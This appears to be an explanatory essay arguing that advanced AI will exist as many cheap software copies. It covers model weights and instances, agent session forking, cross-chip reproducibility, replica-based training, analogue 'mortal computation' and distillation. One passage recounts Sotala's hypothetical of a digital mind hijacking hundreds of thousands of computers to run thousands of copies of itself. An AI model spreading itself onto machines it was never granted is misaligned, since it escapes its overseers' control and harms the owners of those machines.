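# Why advanced AI is likely to exist as many software copies, and what follows

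## What it means to copy an AI

Today's advanced AI systems are computer programs, and anyone who has a program can copy it. Several writers therefore expect advanced AI to exist as a large population of software copies made from a few originals. Such a population would be quite unlike a human workforce, where someone has to raise and teach each member separately. "Copying an AI" can mean either of two operations, which produce rather different workers.

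### Weights, training and instances

Suppose a company owns a file of a hundred billion numbers. These are the weights of a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Together, the weights determine how the model responds to input. The program turns the user's words into numbers, combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation to choose the next one. "Model" here means the program together with its weights, whether or not any machine is running it.

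Training produces the weights, which start out as random numbers. The developer's machines feed the program enormous amounts of text, measure how badly it predicts each next token, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Later rounds reward good answers and finished tasks. The developer then freezes the weights and saves them in a file. Running the finished model is called inference, and ordinary inference doesn't change the weights.

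Now the company loads the file onto two servers. On one, a user in Lagos asks about a lease. On the other, a user in Oslo wants help with a spreadsheet. There is still one model, but there are two copies of its weights and two instances. An instance is one running session with its own input and working memory, so the instance in Oslo has no access to anything the user in Lagos typed. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, also distinguishes a single conversation from the trained model behind all the conversations. People who talk about "the AI" often switch between these two meanings.

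The number of instances can differ from the number of weight files. A server normally answers many users at once from a single set of weights, while a large model may need several chips to hold one set. An instance can also move between locations. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability for AI agents, that a single conversation can jump between chips in different parts of the world.

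Training and inference both use compute, which means either computing work, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), or the hardware that does it. In the simplest designs, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the company's model needs roughly 200 billion operations for every token it writes. Copying the file takes almost no compute. Some developers let anyone copy it by releasing the weights to the public, for instance as a download. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, calls a model released this way an open foundation model. Someone who downloads the file has the whole model but still needs a machine to run it on.

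### Copying a model and copying a running agent

An agent is a model inside a loop of ordinary software, often called a harness, that lets it read files, run commands and act on the results over many steps. Suppose a coding agent has spent three days moving a shop's billing system to a new database. It has read most of the billing code, discovered that the obvious approach corrupts refunds, and rewritten forty of the sixty files when the server fails.

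If the shop restarts the agent from the weights alone, the new instance will be as good a programmer as the agent was on its first morning. It will have the same habits of work and know the same programming languages, but it will know nothing about the shop. It will have to read the code again, and it may well try the approach that corrupts refunds. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long running AI agent problem* quotes a post about this difficulty by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

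The other option is to restart from everything the agent has accumulated. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents saves a session to disk as the agent works, including the user's prompt and each command, result and reply. A new instance that loads this record can continue from the earlier analysis and decisions. The toolkit can also "fork" a session, which starts a second session from a copy of the first one's history without changing the original. The shop could fork its agent on the third day and have one continue with the current design while the other tried a different one. Both would have the same record of those three days and separate histories afterward. If the second session runs on a different machine, the shop has to copy the session file there or keep it in shared storage.

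Copying a model duplicates only its weights, while copying a running agent also duplicates its context, notes and stored memory. A thousand copies of a model would be equally able and all new to a job. A thousand copies of an agent that had worked on the job for three days would all start with its experience, including anything it misunderstood on the first day.

In practice the second operation is messier. The fork in Anthropic's toolkit duplicates the conversation but not the files, so if both agents work in the same folder, each sees the other's edits. Restoring the files takes a separate mechanism. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, takes snapshots of the changes its file-editing tools make and keeps those for the hundred most recent checkpoints. Even a resumed session in Claude Code can be incomplete. According to Anthropic's manual, a command that was running when the process crashed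 does not run again, and if the software had already condensed old messages into a summary, the new process loads the summary instead of the messages. Copying the agent also does not duplicate or undo an email it sent on day two.

Resuming from a transcript also takes compute. The file is small, but the model has to process it before it can continue, and Claude Code sometimes warns subscribers how much of their usage allowance a long saved conversation would consume. Partly for such reasons, many agents work from something between bare weights and a full record. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, an agent keeps files of what it has learned and consults them in later sessions. Anthropic also advises that handing results to a fresh session is often more robust than moving transcripts between machines. Human employees hand over to their successors in much the same way, except that the AI successor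 already has all of its predecessor's general skill.

These complications don't look fundamental. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosting service that keeps the log of events outside the software that runs the agent. When that software crashes, the service starts a replacement, which fetches the log and resumes from the last event. An agent built this way is already close to fully copyable, because its history is stored in a form that any suitable machine can read.

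### The contrast with human labour

Human skill can't be copied as a file. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) compares the time and money needed to raise a person with those needed to copy a digital mind. A child takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become capable of productive work, depending on the work. Raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, by a 2010 estimate. A digital mind can be copied very quickly, and the only cost Sotala counted was access to the hardware that runs it.

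The comparison slightly favors the digital side, since it leaves out the cost of developing the original, and "access to the hardware" may be expensive. Even with those costs included, the total grows differently for people and for software. At Sotala's lower figure, raising a thousand people costs 216 million dollars, and the thousandth costs as much as the first. A developer pays for training once, and each further copy adds only the cost of running it. Teaching people also has to be repeated for each person. A surgeon who spends ten years training one apprentice has to spend another ten training the next.

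Sotala sorted the advantages of digital minds into four groups: better hardware, which could let a mind think faster or consider more at once; self-improvement; co-operation; and freedom from certain human handicaps, such as biased reasoning. Copying belongs under co-operation, along with easier communication and the sharing of skills, but it could also help with self-improvement. A mind could try thousands of modifications on thousands of copies, test them at length, and delete the ones that turned out worse.

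Sotala also noticed that nearly all of the advantages outside hardware depend on minds being easy to understand and modify, whereas copying mainly needs enough machines. The point about copying has held up, since developers can duplicate a model's weights even though they still understand its inner workings imperfectly.

The number of copies a group of computers could run depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. Sotala imagined a digital mind that hijacked as many computers as the best malware of the day (up to 350,000), and assumed that personal computers were a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012. If the mind needed 10^13 operations per second, it could run about 12,000 copies of itself. Sotala also cited published estimates of 10^11 and 10^14 operations per second for a human-level AI, which would allow about 1.2 million and 1,200 copies respectively. At 10^18,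 the low end for a detailed simulation of a human brain, the entire hijacked network could not run a single copy at normal speed.

### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting many copies runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI will be a digital program.
2. Anyone who holds such a program can copy it exactly.
3. The machines that run it are plentiful and interchangeable, meaning that any of them can run the same program with the same results for practical purposes.
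4. Running another copy costs far less than training the original.
5. Those who hold the model gain by running many copies.

Therefore advanced AI will probably exist as a large population drawn from few originals.

A large population of AIs is possible because they are digital, can be copied exactly and can run on common machines. The argument that such a population is likely also needs claims about costs and gains, since people won't run many copies if they have no use for them. If training a new model is expensive and copying an existing one is cheap, most people who want an AI worker will run a copy, so there will be few originals.

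The cost premise is only that one more copy costs less than one more training run. A company that runs a great many copies may still spend more on inference in total than it spent on training. If training costs T and running a copy for a year costs r, then each of N copies costs T/N + r in the first year, which is always more than r. With invented figures of a billion dollars for T and 10,000 dollars for r, a single copy costs just over a billion dollars, while 100,000 copies cost 20,000 dollars each.

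Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that a firm that can spread the cost of training over thousands of copies can afford to train each one far more deeply than any employer trains a person. Each copy could have doctoral-level knowledge of every relevant field and be familiar with every system the firm uses. Patel gave the essay's overall picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right, but this step depends on little more than the arithmetic above.

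The argument requires all five premises, but it does not require the copies to be conscious or to stay alike once they start work. The premises of exact copying and interchangeable machines would both fail on what Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal hardware, where learned knowledge works only in the device where it was learned. If a model's owner had work for only one instance, every premise except the last would hold, and there would be no population of copies.

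### From uploads to trained models

This reasoning predates the AI systems it now describes. In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson published an essay on uploads, human minds scanned from brains and run as software, and argued that copying them would cause a population explosion and push wages down. Sotala drew on that work in 2012 and extended it to digital minds in general, including AI not modeled on any particular brain. By the time Shulman and Bostrom wrote *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), progress in machine learning had become the reason to take the prospect seriously. They treated easy and exact reproduction as a basic feature of software, and added that an owner who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a mature copy of the latest version. Patel's essay explicitly excludes emulated humans and discusses the descendants of language models. Arbel and his co-authors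 open their article with a household assistant in 2030 that spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and they note that Kimi K2.5, a model already on the market, can direct up to 100 sub-agents. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026), a November paper on economic institutions for artificial agents, starts from the premise that a skill can be copied exactly and cheaply, while the compute to run it remains scarce.

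Hanson wrote about uploads because he thought that designing an intelligent program might be too hard. Engineers could perhaps reproduce a brain piece by piece without understanding how the whole worked, much as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding it. Training turned out to be another way to make an intelligent program without designing one. The early reasoning about uploads therefore also applies to trained AI wherever it depends only on a mind being software. Such a mind can be copied exactly, work without first having a childhood, and return to a saved state, and the number of copies can grow as fast as people can build and pay for machines.

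The parts about motive apply less well to trained models. Hanson's upload is a person who asks whether a copy's life would be worth living, and at what wage, and much of his account of population growth depends on the answers. Nobody has to persuade a trained model to be copied. Whoever holds the weights decides how many instances to run, so the fifth premise concerns the holder's gain rather than the wishes of the copied mind.

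A brain stores skills and memories in the same tissue, so copying an uploaded lawyer would copy her memories of her marriage and her last case along with her legal skills. A present-day model stores what it learned in training in its weights and what it learned on the job in text, so its owner can copy either without the other. If a future model kept changing its own weights as it worked, it would be more like an upload, because copying its current weights would also copy some of its experience.

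## Why advanced AI would be software that runs on interchangeable machines

A developer can move a model from one chip to another without changing its weights, even though no two chips are physically identical. Transistors differ slightly in size, some chips run hotter than others, and voltages fluctuate, but digital circuits remove the small errors these differences cause before they can build up.

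### How digital circuits remove errors

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), a lecture, shows what happens without this correction. An analogue circuit represents the brightness of each point in a picture as a voltage, from 0 volts for black to 1 volt for white. The picture passes through a chain of blocks, some of which copy the voltage while others invert it. If the number of inverting blocks is even, the picture should come out unchanged, but it comes out blurred. Each block adds a small error, and the next block treats a 0.50 that has drifted to 0.52 the same as a voltage that was meant to be 0.52, so the picture gets worse as the chain gets longer.

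A digital circuit has equally imperfect parts but uses only two values. Suppose every gate treats an input below 0.3 volts as a 0 and an input above 0.7 as a 1, and must output either less than 0.2 volts or more than 0.8. One gate outputs 0.85 volts, and noise on the wire reduces this to 0.75. The next gate treats that as a 1 and outputs more than 0.8 volts, so errors like this don't accumulate, however long the chain of gates.

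In most physical systems, small errors grow. Turing wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Small errors don't grow this way in machines that jump between clearly separate states, so someone who knows such a machine's state reasonably well now can predict it reasonably well any number of steps later.

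In a common format, each of a model's weights is a string of sixteen bits. Copying the model means copying these strings. The disk, the cable and the memory each restore every bit along the way, so a copy of a copy is as good as the original. Whoever makes the copy can confirm that the two files match by computing a short checksum from each.

The correction fails if a defective circuit produces the wrong bit outright. When nothing signals the mistake, engineers call it silent data corruption. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Meta in which 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion, jumped by more than ten million. Similar numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, about 5% of the total, in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing). Meta's engineers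 traced all 37 to seven host machines. To find such hosts, they run the same deterministic training on many machines and look for any whose results differ. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes a similar comparison between healthy and unhealthy machines. The method works only because healthy machines of the same type produce identical results, down to the last bit.

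### One program, many machines

Turing's paper also explains that digital computers are universal, meaning that one with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, can mimic any machine with discrete states. A program therefore doesn't have to run on only one design of machine, which makes exact copies of it more useful.

In everyday computing, the link between program and machine is the instruction set, a fixed list of the operations a processor can carry out. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, calls it the boundary between software and hardware. A manufacturer can redesign the circuits, and old programs will still run as long as the listed operations do what they did before.

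In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) went further and made an ordinary processor reproduce the rounding errors of NVIDIA GPUs. They fed the GPUs carefully chosen sums to work out the order in which the chips add numbers and how they round. They then wrote a simulator that performs the same matrix multiplications, which make up most of a language model's work, on the ordinary processor. Its results matched those of three generations of GPU bit for bit, including on matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers.

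Universality lets any computer run the same software in principle, but only machines fast enough to be worth running are interchangeable in practice. The model with a hundred billion weights from the previous section takes up 200 gigabytes at sixteen bits per weight. A laptop that had to read all the weights from its disk for each token, at five gigabytes a second, would need 40 seconds per token and over five hours for a 500-token answer.

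Universality also doesn't prove that advanced AI will be digital. Turing's result is about machines with discrete states and ignores speed, so some analogue device could conceivably do things that no digital computer could do fast enough to be useful. The case for the first premise rests mainly on how people build AI now. Hinton explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital computing takes a lot of energy and precise manufacturing, but in return lets exactly the same model run on physically different hardware. Developers could one day give up that benefit to save energy, as in what Hinton calls mortal computation, but they would also have to give up the way they now train and serve models.

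### What identical weights do in training

Large training runs keep many copies of the same weights and update them together. In the system Salpekar and colleagues describe, each group of thousands of GPUs holds one full copy, called a replica, and processes its own batch of text. Each replica calculates a gradient, which measures how the prediction error would change if each weight rose slightly. The replicas add up their gradients, and all of them use the same total to update their weights.

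For example, suppose a weight is 0.50 in each of four replicas. Their batches give gradients of 0.2, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3, which sum to 0.8. With a step size of 0.05, each replica subtracts 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 and ends the step at 0.46. Real systems use a more elaborate update rule and do this for every weight, and a step takes about 20 seconds at Meta's scale. Each replica has now learned from all four batches, and all four still hold the same model. If one replica had started at 0.90 instead, its gradient would have been computed for a different model, so adding it to the others would have made little sense.

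Identical weights also let a training run survive broken hardware. Meta's group expects a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. If the whole run stopped for ten minutes each time, only 44% of the time would go to training. Their system lets the healthy replicas keep training. A replica that needs repair restarts with standby GPUs in place of the broken ones and copies the current weights from the other replicas while they work on the next batch. It contributes a gradient of zero for that step, then applies the same total gradient as the others, which makes it identical to them again. This raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

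Other groups use the same property in different ways. *PHOENIX* (2026), a system tested on up to 512 GPUs, replaces failed machines with spares in under 40 seconds without ending the job. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that saving a checkpoint, a complete record of the training state, after every step slowed training by less than 0.9%. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time training. When ByteDance's engineers change the code, they sometimes rewind the run by a few steps and check that the new error curve matches the old one bit for bit.

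### Serving one model on three makes of chip

A company that serves a model loads the model's weights onto many groups of machines and sends each request to a group with room for it. The groups can use different chips. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and applies "strict equivalence standards" so that users get answers of the same quality from all three.

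In August and September 2025 it fell short of that standard. One of the three faults was a routing error, unrelated to the make of chip, that sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour.

The other two faults occurred only on TPUs. In one, a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the answer. The other involved the compiler, the program that translates code into a chip's instructions. Anthropic had been using a shortcut to find the most probable tokens. On TPUs, the compiled version of this shortcut could give answers that were entirely wrong, though this happened only with some model setups and some sizes of batch. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.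 The problem appeared after engineers removed an earlier workaround that had hidden it.

Anthropic fixed all three faults without retraining anything, because the weights had been fine throughout. It corrected the routing, undid the faulty changes, and replaced the shortcut with an exact method that was slightly less efficient. But the faults lasted for weeks, partly because the company's tests missed the damage, since Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Keeping platforms equivalent takes continual checking, because a company can lose that equivalence without noticing.

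Developers have also trained models on more than one make of chip. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) reports runs that used both vendors' chips at once. Their error curves closely overlapped those of single-vendor runs, though the tests lasted only 500 steps. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on the Ling 2.0 models, compares training on NVIDIA's Hopper chips with training on other GPUs. The difference in error hovered around zero and averaged no more than one-thousandth.

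### When identical weights give different answers

Two instances of one model often answer the same question differently. Much of this variation is deliberate, since the program normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. An operator can make the draws repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes the draws, because the program then always takes the most probable token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed does not remove differences in the arithmetic.

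*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, measured how much a model's output still varies at temperature zero. The company asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

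The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add up thousands of products at a time, and the order still affects the result.

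The order changes because servers process many users' requests together in a batch. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the exact probabilities in one user's answer depend on how many other people are using the server. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines to add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, built on this work.

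Changing the type of chip changes the order too. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, always taking the most probable token. Depending on the model and the test, at least two of the GPUs produced different text for 31% to 100% of problems.

Those figures sound worse than they are, because a different GPU can change which token is chosen only when the top two are nearly tied. At about 1% of positions, the leading token was at most about 10% more probable than the runner-up, and a different GPU typically shifted that ratio by about 6%. But a long answer contains many chances for a change. If each token changes with probability p, an answer of L tokens stays the same throughout with probability (1 − p)^L. If p is one in a thousand, 86% of 2,000-token answers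 will differ somewhere. After the first different token, the two instances continue from different text, and their answers may drift further apart.

Cooper and colleagues then fixed the order of addition in the model's main calculations and used 32-bit arithmetic. The differences disappeared in eleven of twelve combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, the output for one problem still differed, but the final answer was the same on all three GPUs.

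Results from different vendors' chips differ even more at the level of bits. Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, ran the same models on an NVIDIA A100 and an AMD MI210. For Jais, a model with eight billion weights, fewer than 10% of the raw scores for possible next tokens matched exactly. Yet 93.5% of its answers were word for word the same, partly because they averaged only 12.5 tokens. Another model, OLMoE, gave answers that ran to 1,024 tokens, and about a third of them were identical on both chips. The researchers traced one source of the mismatch to the way each vendor's matrix instructions add numbers. When they had both chips add one number at a time in a fixed order, all 15,552 results in their test matched exactly.

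So the differences come from the design of the chip and the software, not from the individual piece of silicon. Hawkeye's simulator only has to match the type of GPU that did the original calculation, and a healthy A100 can stand in for any other. This matters for copying because a model tuned on one A100 might work badly on the next if each had its own quirks.

"Exact copy" can therefore mean identical files, identical outputs or equivalent behaviour. Identical files are easy to make and check. Operators willing to give up some speed can get identical outputs on one type of chip, and nearly identical outputs across NVIDIA's chip types, though Cooper and colleagues still consider exact agreement across vendors an open problem. Equivalent behaviour means that copies do equally good work even when their wording differs, and the premise that machines are interchangeable requires only this.

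The evidence that a model behaves the same way on different machines is good but not perfect. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With 16-bit arithmetic, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, but the competition has only 30 problems, so this is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point. Using 32-bit arithmetic nearly eliminated the variation on both.

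Small numerical differences can also have lasting effects if someone trains a model on the outputs. Fuadi and colleagues trained two student models to imitate the same teacher, which ran on AMD chips for one student and NVIDIA chips for the other. The students gave different answers to 431 of the about 14,000 questions on MMLU, a general knowledge test. That is close enough for a developer who wants a second worker as good as the first, but an auditor who wants to replay exactly what a model did would need identical outputs.

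### What it costs to move a model

Memory is the most obvious obstacle. The 200-gigabyte model needs at least three chips with 80 gigabytes each, before counting any working memory, and Anthropic splits its models across tens of chips or more. These chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so they also need fast links. In Meta's network, the delay between GPUs is 7 times as long across racks as within a rack, and 30 times as long across buildings. Meta therefore keeps each replica close together and sends only gradients between buildings. For a large model, the interchangeable unit is a well-connected group of chips. A hundred gaming computers in a hundred cities might have enough total memory for the model and still be useless for serving it.

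Software ties models to vendors as well. Programmers tailor the routines that do the heavy arithmetic to particular chips, very often with NVIDIA's CUDA tools. *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that "portability is not automatic", because a method that relies on such routines may need new ones for AMD's chips, along with converted number formats and new tests. Even the choice of number format can stop a model from working. The model Jais produces internal values of around 120,000, and one common sixteen-bit format can't represent anything above 65,504. When Fuadi and colleagues ran Jais in that format, it failed to give usable numbers, but it ran normally in the other common sixteen-bit format.

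Moving a training run between platforms has taken engineering work. The developers of the Ling models report in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) that they checked the basic operations on both platforms before moving, but the error curves still diverged significantly afterwards. They had to align the operations completely, down to the matrix multiplications. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a project with thousands of devices, where engineers found a large divergence between platforms and fixed it before the full run began.

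In both cases the move succeeded, and the work did not have to be repeated for each copy. An owner who runs many copies can spread the cost of the move over all of them, as with the cost of training. Someone with a single copy would usually do better to rent the hardware it already works on. Companies that buy chips in large quantities have good reason to pay for the move. In November 2025 the chip analysts Dylan Patel, Xie and Nishball reported in *TPUv7* that Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3, in their view the two best models in the world, were mostly trained and run on Google's and Amazon's chips. They asked whether NVIDIA's advantage from CUDA was ending.

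## Hardware that would make an AI impossible to copy

Developers can move a model from one make of chip to another because digital circuits suppress the physical differences between devices. Some researchers would rather build machines that exploit those differences. An AI that learned on such a machine might not work on any other, in which case the argument for many copies would not apply to it.

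### Mortal computation

Hinton proposed machines of this kind in section 9 of *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). A digital chip uses energy to force every voltage to a clear 0 or 1. An analogue chip can store a weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through a component, and apply the input as a voltage. The current equals the voltage times the conductance, so the component multiplies the two numbers. If many components feed the same wire, their currents add up. A neural network mostly does this kind of multiplication and addition, and the chip saves further energy because the weights don't have to travel from a separate memory.

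But no two components are quite alike. Suppose training adjusts a circuit's amplification dial until the circuit doubles its input. The right setting is 5.3 on one chip and 4.6 on another because their transistors differ. If someone copies the 5.3 setting to the second chip, its circuit multiplies the input by 2.3 instead of 2. After ten such stages in a row, the signal is about four times too strong.

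Engineers normally try to counter this variation. Hinton suggested letting the learning procedure adapt to it, so that nobody would have to measure it or remove it in manufacturing. Kleiner quotes him as writing that the learned values "are only useful for that specific hardware instance". The knowledge dies with the device, so Hinton called this mortal computation. The benefit would be very low power use. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Hinton's view that mortal computation "may be the only option" for running a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

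In the abstract of his lecture *Two Paths to Intelligence* (Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2023), Hinton weighed this saving against the loss of copying. Digital copies can pool what they learn, while each analogue machine would have to learn for itself. Hinton was the first to describe this threat to the software premise, but he concluded that digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge, and he expects software to win out over analogue hardware.

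One reason is backpropagation, the standard method of calculating gradients. It starts from the error in the output and works back through the layers, multiplying at each one by how strongly that layer's output responds to its input. On a digital chip, the software can calculate these responses from the equations, but on an analogue chip nobody knows them exactly. If the software uses a value of 2 for a circuit that multiplies its input by 2.3, the gradient for every earlier layer is wrong.

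*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) explains why the obvious remedies work poorly. Extra analogue circuits for the backward pass have their own mismatches, which distort the gradient. Calculating the responses digitally requires converters between every pair of layers, and these can use more energy than the analogue computation itself. An engineer could also change each weight slightly in turn and measure the output, but a model with a hundred billion weights would need a hundred billion measurements for a single gradient.

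Other methods avoid the backward pass. In Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, each layer adjusts its own weights so that it responds strongly to real data and weakly to fake data. In equilibrium propagation, the circuit settles into a stable state twice, the second time with a weak push toward the right answer. Each weight then changes according to the difference between the squared voltages across its component in the two states. The measured voltages already reflect the component's quirks.

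*Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) also describes a compromise in which the device does the forward pass and an approximate digital model does the backward pass. The gradient only has to point in roughly the right direction. This approach has worked on optical, mechanical and electronic devices, including one with 10,000 adjustable parameters. But the review found no method that had matched ordinary backpropagation at scale.

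### Does general intelligence need mortal hardware?

Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, go further than Hinton and argue that artificial general intelligence may require mortal computation. They argue this partly on grounds of energy use, since by their figures moving data between a processor and off-chip memory takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic on that data. They also argue that intelligent behaviour grows out of an organism's need to keep itself in existence, so a machine without that need lacks the basis for general intelligence.

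Their definition requires a mortal computer to have a boundary with its surroundings, internal states that it must maintain in order to persist, processes that maintain those states, and learning that helps to maintain them. Its designers must also develop the hardware and software together. Their examples include Ashby's homeostat, an electromechanical device that tried different settings of its own switches until its variables returned to a safe range, and xenobots, small self-healing machines made of frog cells. None of these has anything like a person's range of skills.

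The same digital model can write code, answer questions and summarise documents with little or no extra training for each task. In 2023 Ororbia and Friston called the AI of the day powerful but narrow, which was already debatable and is now hard to defend. They could reply, correctly, that such a model still does nothing to keep itself alive, but then "general intelligence" means something like living as an organism does. The argument about copies only concerns AI that can do the work people want from it.

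Kleiner formally defines a computation as immortal if someone can build it by chaining and combining operations from a fixed reference set, such as a processor's instruction set, and as mortal if no such set exists. Every computer program is immortal by this definition, including every current language model. Kleiner argues that if consciousness is a computation, and some animals that can't run programs are conscious, then consciousness is a mortal computation. The skills of digital models can't refute this, because it is a claim about experience rather than ability. Kleiner leaves open whether an immortal computation could realise a mortal one.

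Computability theory gives another reason to doubt that mortal hardware can do things that software can't. In a section of Ulmann and colleagues' review, the computer scientist Olivier Bournez explains that standard analogue computers can compute exactly the same functions as Turing machines. An idealised analogue device with infinitely precise numbers could do more, but it would lose that extra power if it had to tolerate even tiny disturbances, as any real device must. Analogue hardware could still be faster or cheaper.

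### Distillation as a substitute for copying

Even if nobody can copy a device's weights, a second device can learn from the first through distillation, in which a student system learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Both receive the same input, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring its output closer to the teacher's. With a language model, the best target is the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next token. After "The patient is allergic to", a teacher might give "penicillin" 60%, "peanuts" 25% and "Tuesday" almost nothing. The student learns much more from these probabilities than from the single word "penicillin".

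Training a student on a teacher's outputs is still what Hinton's lecture abstract calls "a slow and painful process". A link that carries ten gigabits a second can copy the 200-gigabyte model from earlier in under three minutes. That file contains 1.6 trillion bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17, so a student trained only on the teacher's text would need over 90 billion tokens to receive as much information. This is a rough guide, since full probabilities carry more information and the student needs only similar behaviour, not the same weights. But the teacher has to produce every example and the student has to train on it.

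Distillation also loses knowledge. If the teacher can handle a rare billing fault but no training example includes it, the student may never learn to handle it. Two students of the same teacher can also differ, as Fuadi and colleagues' student models did.

The teacher also has to be working, because if an analogue device burns out before anyone has recorded its answers, its knowledge is lost. In the University of Bristol's 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton contrasted this with a digital model, which can survive the total destruction of its hardware if its connection strengths are stored elsewhere.

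### Memristors and neuromorphic chips

There are usually options between making a perfect copy and starting again. *Hinton*, a LessWrong post by a writer called the gears to ascension (2023), suggested scanning an analogue chip to make a rough copy and then using distillation to correct it. The post argued that this should give a better result than distillation alone.

*The Reciprocal tau-Cell* (2026) reports a similar experiment. The researchers trained a small network in software and copied its weights into circuits with different amounts of variation between transistors. Accuracy was 93.3% with the least variation, but with the most, the median fell to 76.7% and the worst circuit reached 53%. Further training on each of the four worst circuits, starting from the copied weights, raised their accuracy from 53–63% to 88–96%, so the copied weights were still a usable starting point.

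Larger models show the same pattern. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the main matrix multiplications of language models on a cluster of 16 analogue chips and did everything else digitally. These chips use flash memory, while many other analogue chips store weights in memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 51.2% for Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model in which one wrong token affects everything after it. It fell only from 70.2% to 62.8% for LLaDA, a model of similar size that fills in a text gradually and leaves uncertain words until later.

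Preparing the weights better can prevent much of the loss. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) simulated the language model Phi-4 on memristor-type arrays one day after the weights were written. Its average score fell from 74.4% to 27.0%. A few very large weights and signals took up most of the hardware's range, leaving little precision for the rest. Karfakis and Gupta transformed the weights to spread out the large values, then reversed the transformation digitally after the analogue step. The score rose to 72.2% without retraining.

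In *Towards transferable lightweight neuromorphic computing through a model-free temporal-switch framework*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a readout, the part of the system that interprets signals from physical memristors, to recognise spoken digits. Three readouts, each trained on a different set of devices, scored 28.2%, 67.8% and 81.8% on a fourth set. A single readout trained on signals from all three sets scored 92.4% on the fourth. It had learned not to depend on the quirks of any one set, which is the opposite of what Hinton proposed.

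In all of this work, engineers treat poor copying as a defect to remove. The defect is sometimes small. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) reports that on each of five randomly chosen analogue chips, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation below 0.14%. The correction can also be small, as in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, where Li, Wu and Chen (2026) leave a model's main weights fixed on the arrays and train only a small set of extra weights to suit the task and the hardware. The owner can copy the main weights as often as needed, and only the extra weights are specific to a particular chip.

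Some "neuromorphic" chips, meaning chips with a brain-inspired design, don't raise the problem at all. Intel's Loihi 2 is digital.

Wright and colleagues propose building a trained model permanently into an analogue material, such as a block of structured glass. Making another copy would mean manufacturing another block. The blocks could share one set of digital corrections if they all behaved alike; otherwise each would need its own. Even with this design, the model is trained before any block is made.

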